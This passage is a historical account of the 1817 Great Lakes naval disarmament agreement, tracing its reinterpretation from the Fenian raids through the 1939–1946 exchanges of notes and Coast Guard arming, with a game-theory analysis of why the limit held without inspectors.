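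### The Fenians and the new Dominion

Six days after Seward withdrew the notice, the British legation complained to him about the Fenian Brotherhood, an organisation of Irish Americans who wanted to end British rule in Ireland. Many Fenians had served in the Union army, and some wanted to strike at Britain by invading Canada. At the start of June 1866, a force under John O'Neill crossed the Niagara River below Buffalo, drove back Canadian troops at Ridgeway, killing several, and then withdrew. The USS Michigan had orders to patrol the river but arrived too late to stop the crossing. The American government then sent troops to the frontier and a revenue cutter to the river.

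Monck reported on 8 June that the Canadian government had chartered steamers and fitted them out as temporary gunboats for the St Lawrence and the lakes, with crews from British warships at Montreal. He soon asked the navy for four more gunboats. As in 1838, Britain was exceeding the limit to keep out raiders from American soil. It did so without giving notice, although the United States had recently given notice over a similar danger. This time Washington seems not to have objected, and it did not give notice either. The Canadian government was satisfied with American efforts to stop the Fenians, which probably made the matter less sensitive. When reports of another invasion arrived in 1870, the Michigan was the only American government vessel on the lakes ready for service, according to Callahan.

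In July 1867 three of the British colonies united as the Dominion of Canada, which controlled only its internal affairs. Britain still conducted its foreign relations and remained the party to the agreement, so Canada had nothing to sign, although McManus writes that it embraced the agreement "upon its independence". The United States did not treat the new Dominion as a reason to reopen the terms.

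In 1871 Britain and the United States settled many of the quarrels behind the 1864 notice in the Treaty of Washington. The largest concerned American claims for merchant ships destroyed by the Alabama and other British-built Confederate warships. Senator Chandler of Michigan had proposed demanding payment on 14 December 1864, the day after the judge in Montreal released the St Albans raiders, but another senator's objection delayed the proposal. Under the treaty, arbitrators in Geneva awarded the United States $15.5 million for these claims in 1872. The treaty also covered fishing and navigation on the lakes and canals, but it did not change the naval limit. Sir John A. Macdonald, Canada's prime minister, was one of the British negotiators and persuaded a reluctant Canadian parliament to approve the parts that needed its consent.

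Canada gradually took over Britain's place in the agreement as it gained control of its own diplomacy in the twentieth century. By 1946 Canada's ambassador in Washington was exchanging notes with the State Department about the lakes, and neither side mentioned Britain's consent.

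## How was the limit reinterpreted from the 1890s to today?

In 1890 American shipbuilders on the Great Lakes began to press for a change in the agreement because they wanted some of the navy's contracts for steel ships. That year F. W. Wheeler and Company, of West Bay City, Michigan, made the lowest bid for the Bancroft, a practice ship for the Naval Academy. According to *Neutrality of the American Lakes*, the Navy Department did not consider the bid because it thought that building the ship there might break the agreement. The Bancroft would have gone straight to the Atlantic, but the 1817 notes banned building warships on the lakes whatever their destination.

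The navy's one old ship on the lakes, the USS Michigan, was also becoming an embarrassment. In the spring of 1890 several Chicago clubs asked Congress to replace it before the city's World's Fair, warning that it would "excite ridicule" among foreign visitors who knew modern warships. The naval committee took no action, and the fair exhibited a model warship made of brick.

### Contracts the lake yards could not have

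Senator James McMillan of Michigan thought the decision on the Bancroft was unfair to the inland shipyards. In April 1892 he presented a petition from iron-ship builders on the lakes asking for an early end to the agreement. His questions led to the report in which Secretary of State John Foster told the Senate that the agreement was still in force. Foster also recommended changing it, citing steam power, the Canadian canals and the experience of the Civil War, and called it "obsolete in practice".

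Congress had little interest in this. McMillan himself looked into the matter and concluded that a change could only help Britain and hurt the United States. The Canadian shore was almost empty, he argued, while the American side had crowded cities and a huge merchant fleet that a single modern British gunboat would constantly threaten. He thought the chance to build a small warship now and then was not worth that risk. Representative Chipman, also of Michigan, wanted to keep the limit at least until the United States had its own ship canals from the lakes to the Hudson River, because Britain controlled the St Lawrence. Hilary Herbert, who chaired the House naval committee, preferred to have no warships on the lakes in peacetime. If war came, he said, the army should seize the Welland Canal and destroy it with dynamite.

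Castlereagh had worried in 1816 that disarmament would favour the Americans because they were closer to the lakes. By 1892 the Americans had so much property on the shore that their politicians saw the limit as protection for it.

A quarrel over customs vessels complicated the shipbuilders' case. Canada was building three ships, which it called revenue cutters, at Owen Sound on Lake Huron, and US Treasury officials believed that their design violated the agreement. Britain had made the same complaint about American cutters in 1858, and Washington had held that customs vessels were not part of the navy. The three American cutters on the lakes in the early 1890s measured between 281 and 449 tons, and the one at Detroit carried five guns. A Canadian minister, C. H. Tupper, replied that Canada's ships were meant for customs work and for protecting fisheries. The Marine Review treated the alarm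 as a lobbying effort, since the Treasury officer who had reported on the Canadian ships wanted Congress to pay for two new American cutters. The magazine, published in the shipbuilding city of Cleveland, favored keeping the agreement, which had saved both countries the cost of a fleet, but revising it to let the lake yards build warships for the ocean.

In October 1895, the Navy Department refused to award the Detroit Dry Dock Company a contract for two gunboats, although it was the lowest bidder. Herbert, by then Secretary of the Navy, said that the firm should have had the contract if the agreement had read "build and maintain" instead of "build or maintain". The phrase in the notes is actually "built or armed", which has the same effect because either act alone is a breach. An eastern shipbuilder wrote to a member of the cabinet that the whole treaty belonged in the waste basket.

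President Grover Cleveland upheld Herbert's decision. He said the agreement was "too explicit to be explained away". He accepted that conditions had changed and that this might justify ending the agreement by giving notice, but not "such a plain disregard of it".

The ruling probably hurt the yards less than they claimed. As Callahan pointed out, a warship built on the lakes could reach the ocean only through Canadian canals, so its builders would have needed British permission anyway, and the canals could take only boats that drew less than twelve feet. Washington was also badly placed to ask for permission, because it had once refused to let a ship carrying Canadian troops through the American canal at Sault Ste Marie. The depth of the canals also weakened the claim, made by American canal promoters to a House committee in 1892, that Britain could send almost its whole navy into the lakes.

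In November 1895 campaigners in Detroit sent a circular to other lake cities to win support for ending the agreement. They argued that, given the value of the lake trade, the United States had better reason to keep a fleet on the Great Lakes than on the coast of China or Japan. The mayor of Port Huron, Michigan, declined to join them, writing that the limit had given Americans "almost undisputed possession of our great inland seas". The campaign never reached Congress.

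A few weeks later Cleveland threatened Britain with war over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. The Canadian government ordered 40,000 rifles for its militia and began to negotiate for lake steamers that it could turn into cruisers. American officials had already proposed storing rapid-fire guns for their own merchant ships. The agreement covered neither plan. The crisis passed early in 1896, and neither government gave notice to end the agreement. Stacey (1996) writes in *The Undefended Border* (a booklet first published in 1953) that this was the last time an Anglo-American crisis led Canada to prepare its defences against the United States.

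### Training ships and the commission of 1898

The naval militias were volunteer units, run by the states, that trained men to serve with the navy in wartime. Those in the lake states needed ships to practise on, and by 1898 the Navy Department had received a request to send an old warship, the Yantic, to the Michigan militia. The federal government did not control the militia, but Callahan thought bringing the ship up the St Lawrence might look like an attempt to evade the agreement.

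In May 1898 Britain and the United States created a Joint High Commission to settle a list of disputes involving Canada, and revision of the agreement was on the list. Secretary of State John Hay later described the American aims to the Senate in an account printed in the Marine Review as *Statement from Secretary Hay Relative to the Construction of Vessels of War* (1900). The American commissioners were to seek a declaration that building warships on the lakes did not violate the "true spirit and intent" of the agreement, so long as nobody used or kept them there. They were also to seek the right to bring such ships out through the Canadian canals, and a statement that training ships for sailors and reserves were not contrary to the agreement.

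The Americans argued that in 1817 a warship built on Lake Ontario had to stay there, so a ban on building warships was a way of banning a fleet. Canals had since made it possible for a yard on the lakes to build gunboats that would serve only elsewhere, and in the American view the negotiators had not meant to forbid that.

This was a reasonable account of why the notes contain no exception for ocean ships, but it did not fit what the American government had said when British ships were at issue. In 1841 Secretary of State Daniel Webster had insisted that the agreement barred building ships as well as equipping them. The account was also open to a practical objection, because a yard with the slipways, tools and workers to build warships for the Atlantic could build them for the lakes in a war. Regular navy contracts would therefore have given the United States much of what it needed to exceed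 the limit quickly.

Hay reported satisfactory progress before the talks stopped, but McManus writes that Canada was not ready to accept the American terms because it still suspected American motives. Those terms included keeping old but armed warships on the lakes for training. The commission broke down in 1899, when Canada refused to continue until the two sides had settled the Alaska boundary.

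### Ships admitted one at a time

The militias still got their ships without a revision of the agreement. The ships had to come up through Canadian canals, so the United States asked Canada for permission, and Canada gave it. Sir Wilfrid Laurier, Canada's prime minister from 1896 to 1911, later wrote that Canada had always agreed, though "with some hesitation", because he knew how much pressure the lake states put on their politicians.

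The historian Alvin Gluek, quoted by McManus, wrote that by about 1905 the American force on the lakes included five training ships, three of them strongly armed, with a combined weight of more than 4,000 tons. The agreement allowed each country 400 tons in all, and although the two figures measure ship size differently, the excess was very large. The force also included four revenue cutters, each over the limit, and the Michigan, which by then carried six-pounders, one-pounders and machine guns. Gluek concluded that the balance of naval power on the lakes had shifted to the United States. He called the process an "invisible revision" because the text of 1817 had not changed.

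Elihu Root, who became Secretary of State in 1905, ordered a review of the agreement. The review recommended that both countries keep "limited and equal naval forces suited to modern conditions" and not increase them unless their national security was in danger. Equality would have required either a larger Canadian force or a smaller American one, and neither government adopted the recommendation.

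William Howard Taft, the Secretary of War, and James Bryce, the British ambassador, instead reached an informal understanding. The United States could keep more ships on the lakes than the 1817 notes allowed if they were lightly armed and if, in peacetime, Canada consented to their entry. McManus dates the understanding to 1906, but Bryce did not become ambassador until 1907, so it was probably reached a year or so later. The agreement had simply banned extra ships, whereas the understanding gave Canada a say over each one but set no limit on how many it might be asked to accept.

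The United States broke the understanding in 1909, when it sent the USS Nashville, an old but heavily armed gunboat, up the St Lawrence to the lakes without asking. McManus attributes this to carelessness, since American officials had grown used to getting permission. Few Canadian leaders feared a war, but their government needed the public to see that it controlled the entry of American warships. Bryce took the matter up in Washington and reported in November that Taft, by then president, understood Canada's wish to avoid anything that might cause suspicion and "heartily desired" to see the 1817 arrangement maintained.

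During the First World War the informal system was of little help to Canada, which entered the war in 1914 and could have used the lakes to build ships and train sailors. The United States was neutral until 1917 and could not openly relax the limit in favour of one side.

### The replacement that failed

After the First World War, both governments thought they should put the current limit in writing. In September 1920 Joseph Pope, the head of Canada's Department of External Affairs, told the prime minister that Canada might not be able to hold the Americans to the letter of the agreement. He wanted a clear understanding of how far Canada would let it change. In May 1921 the British ambassador, Sir Auckland Geddes, warned that the US government found it hard to comply with the limits on ships' size and guns and might soon ask for a revision.

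William Lyon Mackenzie King, who became Canada's prime minister at the end of 1921, made the proposal himself on his first official visit to Washington, partly because he wanted Canada to conduct its own dealings with the United States, which Britain had always handled. In a statement of October 1923 he said that people quoted the agreement as an example to the world, and that it needed amendment to meet "the new situations that have arisen". The Secretary of State, Charles Evans Hughes, was equally willing. In May 1923 he described the terms as "long since unresponsive to actual conditions", but thought the agreement had served its purpose because both countries had read it generously.

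Nothing came of the talks. McManus writes that they stalled after four years because the historic importance of the agreement proved too great, and he quotes King's praise of it as one of the most far-sighted acts in the history of either country. But King said this in the same October 1923 statement in which he asked for a revision, so his praise does not explain why he later dropped the request. Elsewhere McManus writes that the talks failed because neither side could accept the changes the other proposed. This explanation fits better with what happened in 1898, when Canada objected to the armed training ships that the Americans most wanted.

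The failure also did the two governments little harm, because the United States could keep asking permission for individual ships and Canada could keep granting it. A new treaty would have had to set a new limit. Either Canada would have had to publicly accept a force on the lakes much larger than its own, or the lake states would have had to give up ships that their militias were already using.

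### Four exchanges of notes

The United States and Canada, which now acted without Britain, finally put changes in writing in June 1939, with war in Europe close. In each of four exchanges of notes over the next seven years, one government proposed a reading of the agreement and the other accepted it, leaving the 1817 terms unamended.

| Notes | Proposed by | What became acceptable | Conditions |
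|---|---|---|---|
| June 1939 | United States | Building warships on the lakes for service at sea; 4-inch guns and target practice on American training ships | No guns on the new ships until they reached the coast; immediate departure; information before work began |
| October and November 1940 | Canada | Fitting guns to new ships while they were still on the lakes | Guns not ready for immediate use there; prompt departure |
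| February and March 1942 | United States | Fully arming new ships and test-firing their guns and torpedo tubes | For the length of the war only |
| November and December 1946 | Canada | Stationing naval ships on the lakes for training | Full information in advance |

The US Navy had five ships on the lakes in 1939, according to Stacey, and all were much larger than 100 tons. It wanted to know whether they could hold target practice and carry 4-inch guns, which were larger than the 18-pounders of 1817. Cordell Hull, the Secretary of State, also proposed to settle the shipyards' old complaint by letting each country build warships on the lakes if it clearly intended them for the sea, told the other country about them before construction started, and moved them out unarmed as soon as they were finished.

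Daniel Roper, the American minister in Ottawa, delivered these proposals on 9 June. He wrote that the technical terms had been obsolete for more than half a century and that both countries had a "clear record" of breaking them. O. D. Skelton, who by then held Pope's old post, accepted on 10 June. The quick reply suggests that the two sides had already agreed on the wording. Skelton's note distinguished the agreement's "underlying objective" from its "technical scheme". Hull's proposal on shipbuilding was close to what American commissioners had sought in 1898, and it permitted the kind of contract that Cleveland had refused in 1895. Cleveland had ruled that the United States could not reinterpret the words on its own, but Hull had the other party's consent.

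Three months later Canada was at war with Germany, and its lake yards were building small anti-submarine vessels for the Atlantic. The condition that these ships leave unarmed became a nuisance, and in the autumn of 1940 Canada asked whether the yards could fit the guns if they were left "incapable of immediate use" on the lakes. The U.S. State Department's *Agreement between the United States and Canada* dates the letters to 30 October and 2 November. The United States was still neutral, but in August President Franklin Roosevelt and King had met at Ogdensburg, New York, and set up the Permanent Joint Board on Defence, a standing group of officials and officers to plan the defence of North America. Because the United States was already planning joint operations with Canada, it had little reason to fear guns on Canadian ships in Lake Ontario.

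The United States entered the war in December 1941 and soon had the same problem. German submarines were attacking ships along the coast, and American commanders wanted vessels from the lake yards to be able to fight when they reached the sea. The U.S. government therefore asked for permission to arm the ships completely and test their weapons before they left. The U.S. State Department dates this exchange to 26 February and 9 March 1942. The permission was to last only as long as the war, as the Americans had suggested.

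In September 1945, as the two countries discussed postwar arrangements, R. M. Macdonnell, the Canadian secretary of the joint defence board, proposed a new agreement. He wrote that the old one rested on "mutual suspicion" and the need to watch naval armaments, while a new one could rest on trust. Lester Pearson, the Canadian ambassador in Washington, thought the two governments should publicise the old agreement because it had lasted 128 years. The governments kept it and reinterpreted it again.

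Hume Wrong, Pearson's successor, wrote to the State Department on 18 November 1946 that both governments recognised that the agreement's detailed provisions did not suit present conditions, but that it had great historic importance as a symbol of friendship. He said they were therefore guided by "the spirit of the Agreement rather than its detailed provisions". He proposed that either country might station naval vessels on the lakes for training if it first gave the other full information about their "number, disposition, functions and armament". Dean Acheson, the Acting Secretary of State, accepted in a note dated 5 December, though some references give the 6th. The Naval Marine Archive prints both notes with the 1817 terms.

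The 1946 notes replaced a fixed limit on training ships with a duty to report them. Either country could now station any number, of any size and with any guns. The 1817 notes had required no reports. The 1939 notes had introduced advance reports on ships under construction, and the 1946 notes extended them to ships in service but still did not provide for inspectors.

The change also weakened Canada's position. Under the understanding between Taft and Bryce, an American training ship needed Canadian consent, but the 1946 notes require only notice. Vasilios Tasikas, a US Coast Guard officer quoted by McManus, writes that the two countries agreed to "notify, inform, and seek concurrence" about their ships. They may well have sought concurrence in practice, but the notes do not mention it.

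The notes did not remove the 1817 limits altogether. They cover ships stationed for training, so a warship sent to the lakes to patrol the border would still count against the old limit. But the notes do not define training, and a government could describe almost any visit that way. Stacey thought the limit had in effect disappeared. He wrote that each country was now ready to see the other put as many ships on the lakes as it liked, because they were no longer suspicious of each other's fleets.

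For the next half century the agreement had mostly symbolic value. Military planners in both countries worried about Soviet bombers and missiles coming over the Arctic, and the lakes became a place to train sailors. On the agreement's 150th anniversary in 1967, President Lyndon Johnson praised it as the oldest arms limitation agreement in the world.

### Machine guns on the cutters

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Americans again saw the lakes as a frontier. Officials feared that terrorists might use small boats to bring weapons or people across the lakes, or attack the bridges and power plants along the shore. Canada and the United States agreed on a joint border plan that December. Under later arrangements, officers of the US Coast Guard and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police served on each other's patrol boats on the lakes.

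The US Coast Guard also began to put heavier weapons on its vessels. According to Tasikas, the United States told Canada that the threat of terrorism made this necessary. The two governments consulted and exchanged notes in April 2003, and the arming went ahead. In 1838 Britain had also cited raiders to justify extra guns, and the American Secretary of State had asked for an explanation.

Washington had long treated the revenue cutters, whose work the Coast Guard inherited, as outside the limit. By consulting Canada about Coast Guard vessels, it treated the practice of giving notice as broader than the text. The notes did not settle whether cutters in general came under the limit, and the 1946 notes had not mentioned armed vessels outside the navy.

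A larger dispute followed in 2006, when the US Coast Guard proposed to make 34 areas of the Great Lakes permanent zones for machine-gun practice with live ammunition. Boaters, fishing crews, tourist businesses and environmental groups objected. David Miller, the mayor of Toronto, called the plan "totally contrary to the long history of peaceful relations" between the two countries on the lakes. The Coast Guard dropped the plan in December.

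McManus counts this as a success for the agreement. He accepts that the plan fell outside the agreement's technical limits but argues that its spirit "managed to override" the proposal. His evidence is thin. The groups he lists had reasons to object that had nothing to do with naval limits, such as stray bullets and lost trade. Miller appealed to peaceful relations and environmental cooperation, and the words McManus quotes do not refer to the agreement. McManus cites no Canadian government protest based on the agreement. Public opposition on both shores is a simpler explanation for the withdrawal, although the long absence of warships had probably helped make gunfire on the lakes seem abnormal.

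The cancelled zones did not disarm the cutters. The Coast Guard kept its weapons and had to find other ways to practise with them.

### The agreement in 2026

The agreement is still in force under its 1817 terms, read in light of the later notes. Either country can end it on six months' notice, but it remains unsettled whether an American president could give that notice without Congress.

Relations between the United States and Canada are now worse than they have been for generations. Trade talks broke down in the summer of 2026, and in August President Donald Trump threatened to rename Lake Ontario. In *O Canada*, an essay on the water disputes that might follow, Dempsey (2026) was less worried about one country "trying to name a shared lake after itself" than about the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909, under which the two countries consult about dams and diversions on the waters they share.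 Either country can leave the treaty on a year's notice, and Dempsey doubted that an impatient administration would wait that long. He also thought that the United States might come to treat its share of the lakes as property to lease or sell. In Dempsey's *Trouble in Shared Waters* (2026), an interview published in September, the historian Daniel Macfarlane said that he had not expected such strain, at least not so soon, because both countries gained so much from working together.

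Military cooperation has suffered too. In November Canada joined a NATO-linked innovation fund. *Canada joins NATO innovation fund, promises ‘business as usual’ with US* (Tucker, 2026) described the investment as a pointed reaction to the Trump administration's dwindling cooperation. Three days later, *Why the U.S. Should Maintain Close Defense Ties with Canada* (Schmitt, 2026) argued that the two countries' interests called for a closer partnership.

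Neither government appears to have accused the other of breaching the naval agreement during these quarrels, or threatened to end it. If the United States gave notice, after six months it could station warships on the lakes for any purpose without telling Canada. It can already send as many training ships as it likes if it reports them first, and its armed cutters patrol the lakes every day.

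## Why did the agreement last?

Either government could have ended the agreement by giving written notice. Only the United States ever gave notice, and it later withdrew it. Historians and political scientists have explained this record in several ways, but their explanations do not all address the same question. Britain and the United States might have stayed at peace even with large fleets on the lakes, and a shortage of money might have led them to remove their warships without any agreement. Both governments could also have abandoned the agreement and still built no warships, so its survival needs a separate explanation.

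The agreement's record is more puzzling because it had no inspectors, although this was not unusual. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, notes that some international institutions monitor states intrusively while others rely on states' own reports, which are often unreliable. Until 1939, Britain and the United States did not even have to send each other regular reports.

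### How a limit can hold without inspectors

Game theorists study promises like this with the prisoner's dilemma, a model in which two sides each choose to keep an agreement or break it. Suppose Britain and the United States make this choice every season. If both keep the limit, each gets a payoff R, which counts the money saved and the lower risk of a clash. If only one builds warships, it gets a larger payoff T, and the other gets the smallest payoff of all. If both build, each gets P, which is less than R because they have paid for fleets that cancel each other out.

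In a single season each side does better by building, whatever the other does, so both build and both get P. Repetition can change the result, because a side that discovers a breach can start building too. The result then depends on two more numbers. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much a government cares about the future. If d is 0.9, a payoff next season is worth nine-tenths of the same payoff now. The detection lag k is the number of seasons in which the builder gets T before the other side finds out and responds. We assume that the agreement then ends and both sides build for good.

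A government that keeps the limit receives R every season, which has a total value of R + dR + d²R + … = R/(1 − d).

A government that breaks the limit receives T in each of the first k seasons and P in every season after that. The first k seasons are worth T(1 − d^k)/(1 − d), and the later seasons are worth d^k × P/(1 − d).

Keeping the limit is at least as good as breaking it if

R/(1 − d) ≥ [T(1 − d^k) + d^k × P]/(1 − d).

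Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives R ≥ T − d^k(T − P), and rearranging gives the condition for restraint:

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side compares what a government gains by cheating, T − R, with what it loses when the other side responds, T − P. The left-hand side falls as the lag grows, because governments give less weight to a later punishment.

The numbers that follow are only illustrations, since nobody has measured these payoffs. Let T be 5, R be 3, P be 1 and d be 0.9. The right-hand side is then 2/4, or 0.5. Because 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53 and 0.9 to the seventh is 0.48, restraint survives a lag of six seasons but not seven. If cheating pays more and T is 9, the right-hand side rises to 6/8, or 0.75, and restraint survives a lag of only two seasons. A government that cares less about the future tolerates even less delay:

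| Payoff from building alone (T) | Longest tolerable lag if d = 0.9 | Longest tolerable lag if d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 seasons | 4 seasons |
| 5 | 6 seasons | 3 seasons |
| 7 | 3 seasons | 1 season |
| 9 | 2 seasons | 1 season |

Ice closed the lakes every winter, so a season here means one year's sailing. A yard could start and finish a very large warship within one season, as one did with St Lawrence. But a ship gave her owner no advantage until she was afloat, and the other side could start to respond as soon as it heard that her keel had been laid. On Lake Ontario that news would have taken days or weeks to arrive, so the lag there was probably less than one season. Even with a lag of one full season, and d at 0.9, restraint holds until T reaches 21, seven times the reward for keeping the limit.

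The lag includes the time needed to respond as well as the time needed to find out. Chauncey knew about St Lawrence well before her launch, but he had no authority to match her and lost command of the lake. After 1817 each side kept old hulls, which made a breakout easier but also shortened the time needed to respond to one. According to Stacey, the Admiralty paid until 1831 for repairs to the ships laid up at Kingston, and one of the huge unfinished American ships stayed on the US Navy's list until 1882.

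Some breaches, such as an extra gun on a schooner beyond Detroit, were harder to see but gave little advantage. Breaches that could have decided a war required large ships, which were easier to see. Steam weakened this protection from the 1830s, because a yard could arm a merchant steamer far more quickly than it could build a warship. But the other side could arm its own steamers just as fast, and the Americans had dozens.

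The model assumes a harsher response to breaches than the governments gave. Washington tolerated the British breach of 1838 for three years, then built one oversized ship in response, and both sides later returned to something near the limit. Such forgiveness weakens the deterrent. If the two sides build for only m seasons after a breach and then go back to the limit, the condition becomes (T − R)(1 − d^k) ≤ (R − P) × d^k × (1 − d^m). With the first set of payoffs, a lag of one season requires at least two seasons of punishment, and a lag of three requires at least five. Governments that forgive breaches therefore need to notice them sooner.

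In the model, each side is also tempted to cheat. But in the 1820s neither side seems to have kept even the four vessels it was allowed, so the payoff from cheating (T) was probably no higher than the payoff from mutual compliance (R). If so, the limit could hold without inspectors. Most explanations of why the agreement lasted are in effect reasons the temptation to cheat was small or the punishment for it large.

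### Canada and the Atlantic coast as hostages

The American commissioners at Ghent had pointed out in 1814 that an invasion of Canada would expose American shipping and the Atlantic coast to the Royal Navy. Each country could badly hurt something the other valued. In a passage of *The North American Democratic Peace* that McManus quotes, Roussel (2004) writes that at the end of the war American armies could still devastate Canada and British ships could still ruin American seaports, so further war "promised to be both devastating and indecisive".

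Both governments planned as if they believed this. Stacey reports that Congress voted more than $8 million for fortifications between 1816 and 1829, of which only about $200,000 went to the Canadian border. The main effort was on the Atlantic coast, where the British had blockaded the ports and burned the public buildings in Washington. British plans for Canada were defensive. According to Friends of Fort York, forts would delay an invader on the main routes while the defenders fell back. This plan could only hold part of the colony until something else, presumably the Royal Navy, made the Americans want peace.

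If fear of these losses kept the peace, both governments should have backed down when a crisis became serious, and they did in the Trent affair. Late in 1861 an American warship stopped the British mail steamer Trent and seized two Confederate envoys. Britain sent about 11,000 troops across the Atlantic, and Stacey thinks the two countries came closer to war than at any time since 1814. Prince Albert softened the British demand, and Lincoln's government let the envoys go. Neither side gave notice to end the lake agreement. Lincoln had another reason for caution because he was already fighting the Confederacy. Flashnick, in a dissertation on Anglo-American crises between the 1820s and 1871, attributes American restraint to naval inferiority, but also to tension between the American sections and cultural affinity with Britain.

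Mutual vulnerability is a weaker explanation for the absence of warships. Two countries that can ruin each other may still compete in arms, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for forty years. The explanation also fits the early twentieth century badly. When the USS Nashville entered the lakes without permission in 1909, Canada had no navy, and Britain was concentrating its fleet in home waters against Germany. Canada was as exposed as ever, while the threat to the American coast had faded. President Taft nevertheless told the British ambassador that he wanted to maintain the arrangement. Roussel himself doubts that a balance of power can explain Canada's security, because he finds little evidence for it.

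### A race that Britain did not expect to win

Britain also had reason to keep the limit because it expected to lose a building race. Lord Stanley had called naval superiority on the lakes "hopeless" in 1844. In February 1865, while the American notice was still running, Queen Victoria wrote in her diary of the "impossibility of our being able to hold Canada". In April 1871 a naval officer, Captain Lindesay Brine, advised that it was unreasonable to expect Canada to sustain a long war with the United States, however much Britain helped. According to Kenneth Bourne's *Britain and the Balance of Power in North America* (1967), a history of British strategy that McManus draws on, the government had come to see American expansion as "inevitable and unwelcome".

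Britain expected to lose a naval race on the lakes, so it gave up little by accepting the limit. In the model, building alone would have benefited Britain only until the Americans caught up, and its payoff from a race was very low. This explains how Britain acted when the agreement was in danger. Pakenham protested against the USS Michigan in 1844, but the British government did not push the dispute far enough to risk the agreement. In 1865 British officials wanted an assurance that Seward had withdrawn his notice completely. Canada's first prime minister, Sir John A. Macdonald, reached a similar conclusion about his own country after the British garrisons left. He chose not to arm the border, and in 1880 he told a British commission that the Americans were so powerful they "could go where they liked".

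Stacey argues that Britain made the sacrifices in 1817 and that the agreement made an American conquest of Canada much more likely if war came again. In his view, Canada survived in 1812 because Britain had prepared in peacetime, above all by having armed vessels on the lakes. If neither side prepared, the one with more people and resources nearby would win. Sir Edward Owen, the British commander on the lakes, protested on these grounds, saying the Americans favoured anything that would "reduce a future contest to a competition of physical force only". Britain's safeguard against this was its ships at Kingston, but by 1831 they had apparently rotted beyond repair. As the ships decayed, Britain had less to give up by keeping the agreement.

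British policy from 1838 to 1846 does not fit this explanation well. Britain armed more ships than the agreement allowed, and kept them after the worst of the raids had ended. During the dispute over the Oregon boundary, which ended in 1846, it also helped pay for three merchant steamers that could serve as warships. Stanley's remark about a hopeless race came in the middle of this period. British officers may have wanted to hold the lakes only for the first weeks of a war, which would have required much less than winning a long race.

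British weakness also cannot explain why the United States, the stronger side, stayed in the agreement. It could have left whenever it wished, and it gave notice in 1864. Its leaders must have thought that command of the lakes was not worth the expense. A fleet there would have been most useful for invading Canada, and after the Civil War President Ulysses Grant saw no need to invade. According to the historian Goldwin Smith, whom McManus quotes, Grant expected Canada to join the United States in time "by natural gravitation".

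### Settlers, trade and treaties

In 1812 the lakes had mattered as supply routes and for relations with the Native nations of the Northwest. Settlement removed both reasons to fight for them. The British had the Rideau Canal from 1832, and trains ran between Montreal and Toronto from 1856. As the lakes lost military value, there was less to gain from breaking the limit. Later spending fits this account. Britain had promised to guarantee a Canadian loan for new forts at Montreal and elsewhere, but in 1873, according to Stacey, it agreed to guarantee a loan for a transcontinental railway instead.

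Settlement also gave the Americans more to protect. By 1864 people on the southern shore feared that their cities would be burned, and this fear helped produce the only notice to end the agreement that either side has given. In the 1890s the Detroit campaigners cited the region's wealth as a reason to build a fleet, while Senator McMillan cited it as a reason to keep the limit. The growth of the frontier therefore did not clearly encourage restraint.

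Trade may also have preserved the agreement by making war between the two countries too expensive. *Canadian Entrepreneurs and the Preservation of the Capitalist Peace* (Smith and Mussio 2016) summarises research suggesting that close economic ties across a border make wars rarer, shorter and less intense. McManus objects that the agreement survived for about a century before Canada and the United States had a substantial trading relationship. But Britain was the other party to the agreement for all that time, and it traded heavily with the United States from the beginning. Lord Liverpool, prime minister when the agreement was made, held that anyone who wished England to prosper must wish the same for America. Policy did not always favour trade, though. In early 1865, when Seward decided to keep the naval limit, Congress was ending the treaty that allowed free trade with Canada.

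Stacey attributes the agreement's survival mainly to diplomacy on other subjects, both in his 1950 article "The Myth of the Unguarded Frontier" and in his booklet on the border. He argues that for more than fifty years after 1817, people on both sides expected another war and built forts to prepare for it. Meanwhile, the governments settled their disputes one at a time. Treaties fixed the boundary of Maine in 1842 and divided Oregon in 1846. The Treaty of Washington of 1871 dealt with the Alabama claims, and in 1872 the German emperor decided who owned the San Juan Islands, off the Pacific coast. Stacey calls the Treaty of Washington the "Great Divide", although it did not mention armaments. He writes that the border disarmed afterwards because "there was no longer any serious international disagreement".

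Fighting along the border continued after the two countries signed the agreement in April 1817, with raids in 1838 and a battle at Ridgeway in 1866, although the historian David Bercuson writes that the signing stopped more than two centuries of "drums along the border." Stacey's date fits the troop withdrawals much better. Britain had about 18,000 regular troops in North America in 1862, and the last of them left Quebec in November 1871. After that, Britain kept garrisons only at the naval station of Halifax and, later, at one on the Pacific coast. The United States did no important work on its border forts after 1872. Some of this would have happened without the treaty, because British taxpayers had long complained about paying to defend self-governing colonies, and Gladstone's government agreed with them.

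Disarmament on the lakes came before the political settlement. Warships had almost disappeared by 1825, when the boundaries of Maine and Oregon were still in dispute. The historian Terrence Fay, whom McManus cites, calculated that ninety per cent of the naval tonnage and ninety-nine per cent of the guns left the lakes in the decades after 1817. By Stacey's own account, Britain had no armed vessel there from 1852 to 1866, a period that includes the Trent affair. The treaties help to explain why nobody has given notice to end the agreement since 1871, but by then it had already lasted fifty-four years while disputes remained unsettled.

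The limit may have helped the governments settle those quarrels. History News Network's *Now Trump's Rashly Attacking Canada?* (2017) argues that a naval race would have made the Oregon dispute more dangerous, because a collision or a miscalculation on the lakes might have started a war. That is plausible, given how much trouble a few searches off Malden had caused in 1816. But the lakes were not disarmed during the dispute. Britain had what Stacey calls a considerable flotilla there, and the United States had the *Michigan*. If the agreement helped, it did so by keeping both forces small, and nobody can know whether larger ones would have clashed.

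### Habit and shared rules

To explain how democracies avoid fighting each other, Roussel argues that the Canadian and American governments came to deal with each other by the rules they followed at home, such as equality before the law and the peaceful settlement of disputes, and based their joint commissions and boards on those rules. McManus applies the idea to the lakes. He argues that the agreement established two norms, to keep few weapons there and to consult before changing the limit, and that later governments inherited both.

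The best evidence comes from cases in which nobody could have forced the stronger side to behave well. In 2003, for example, the United States consulted Canada about the Coast Guard's weapons, although Canada could not have stopped it from going ahead. Expectations had also changed in Canada, which had once built forts against the United States. Stacey writes that during the quarrel over the Alaska boundary in 1903, Prime Minister Laurier reportedly advised the new British commander of the militia not to take his force seriously, because Canada was protected by the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy of keeping European powers out of the Americas.

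Habit explains little about the first fifty years. Colonel Brady had never heard of the agreement in 1840, and a rule cannot restrain officers who don't know it exists. In 1864, after forty-seven years, the Americans still gave notice that they would end it. McManus concedes that the two sides took more than fifty years to meet its conditions even moderately. Roussel's study begins only in 1867, and he describes the growth of the norms as full of violations and dead ends.

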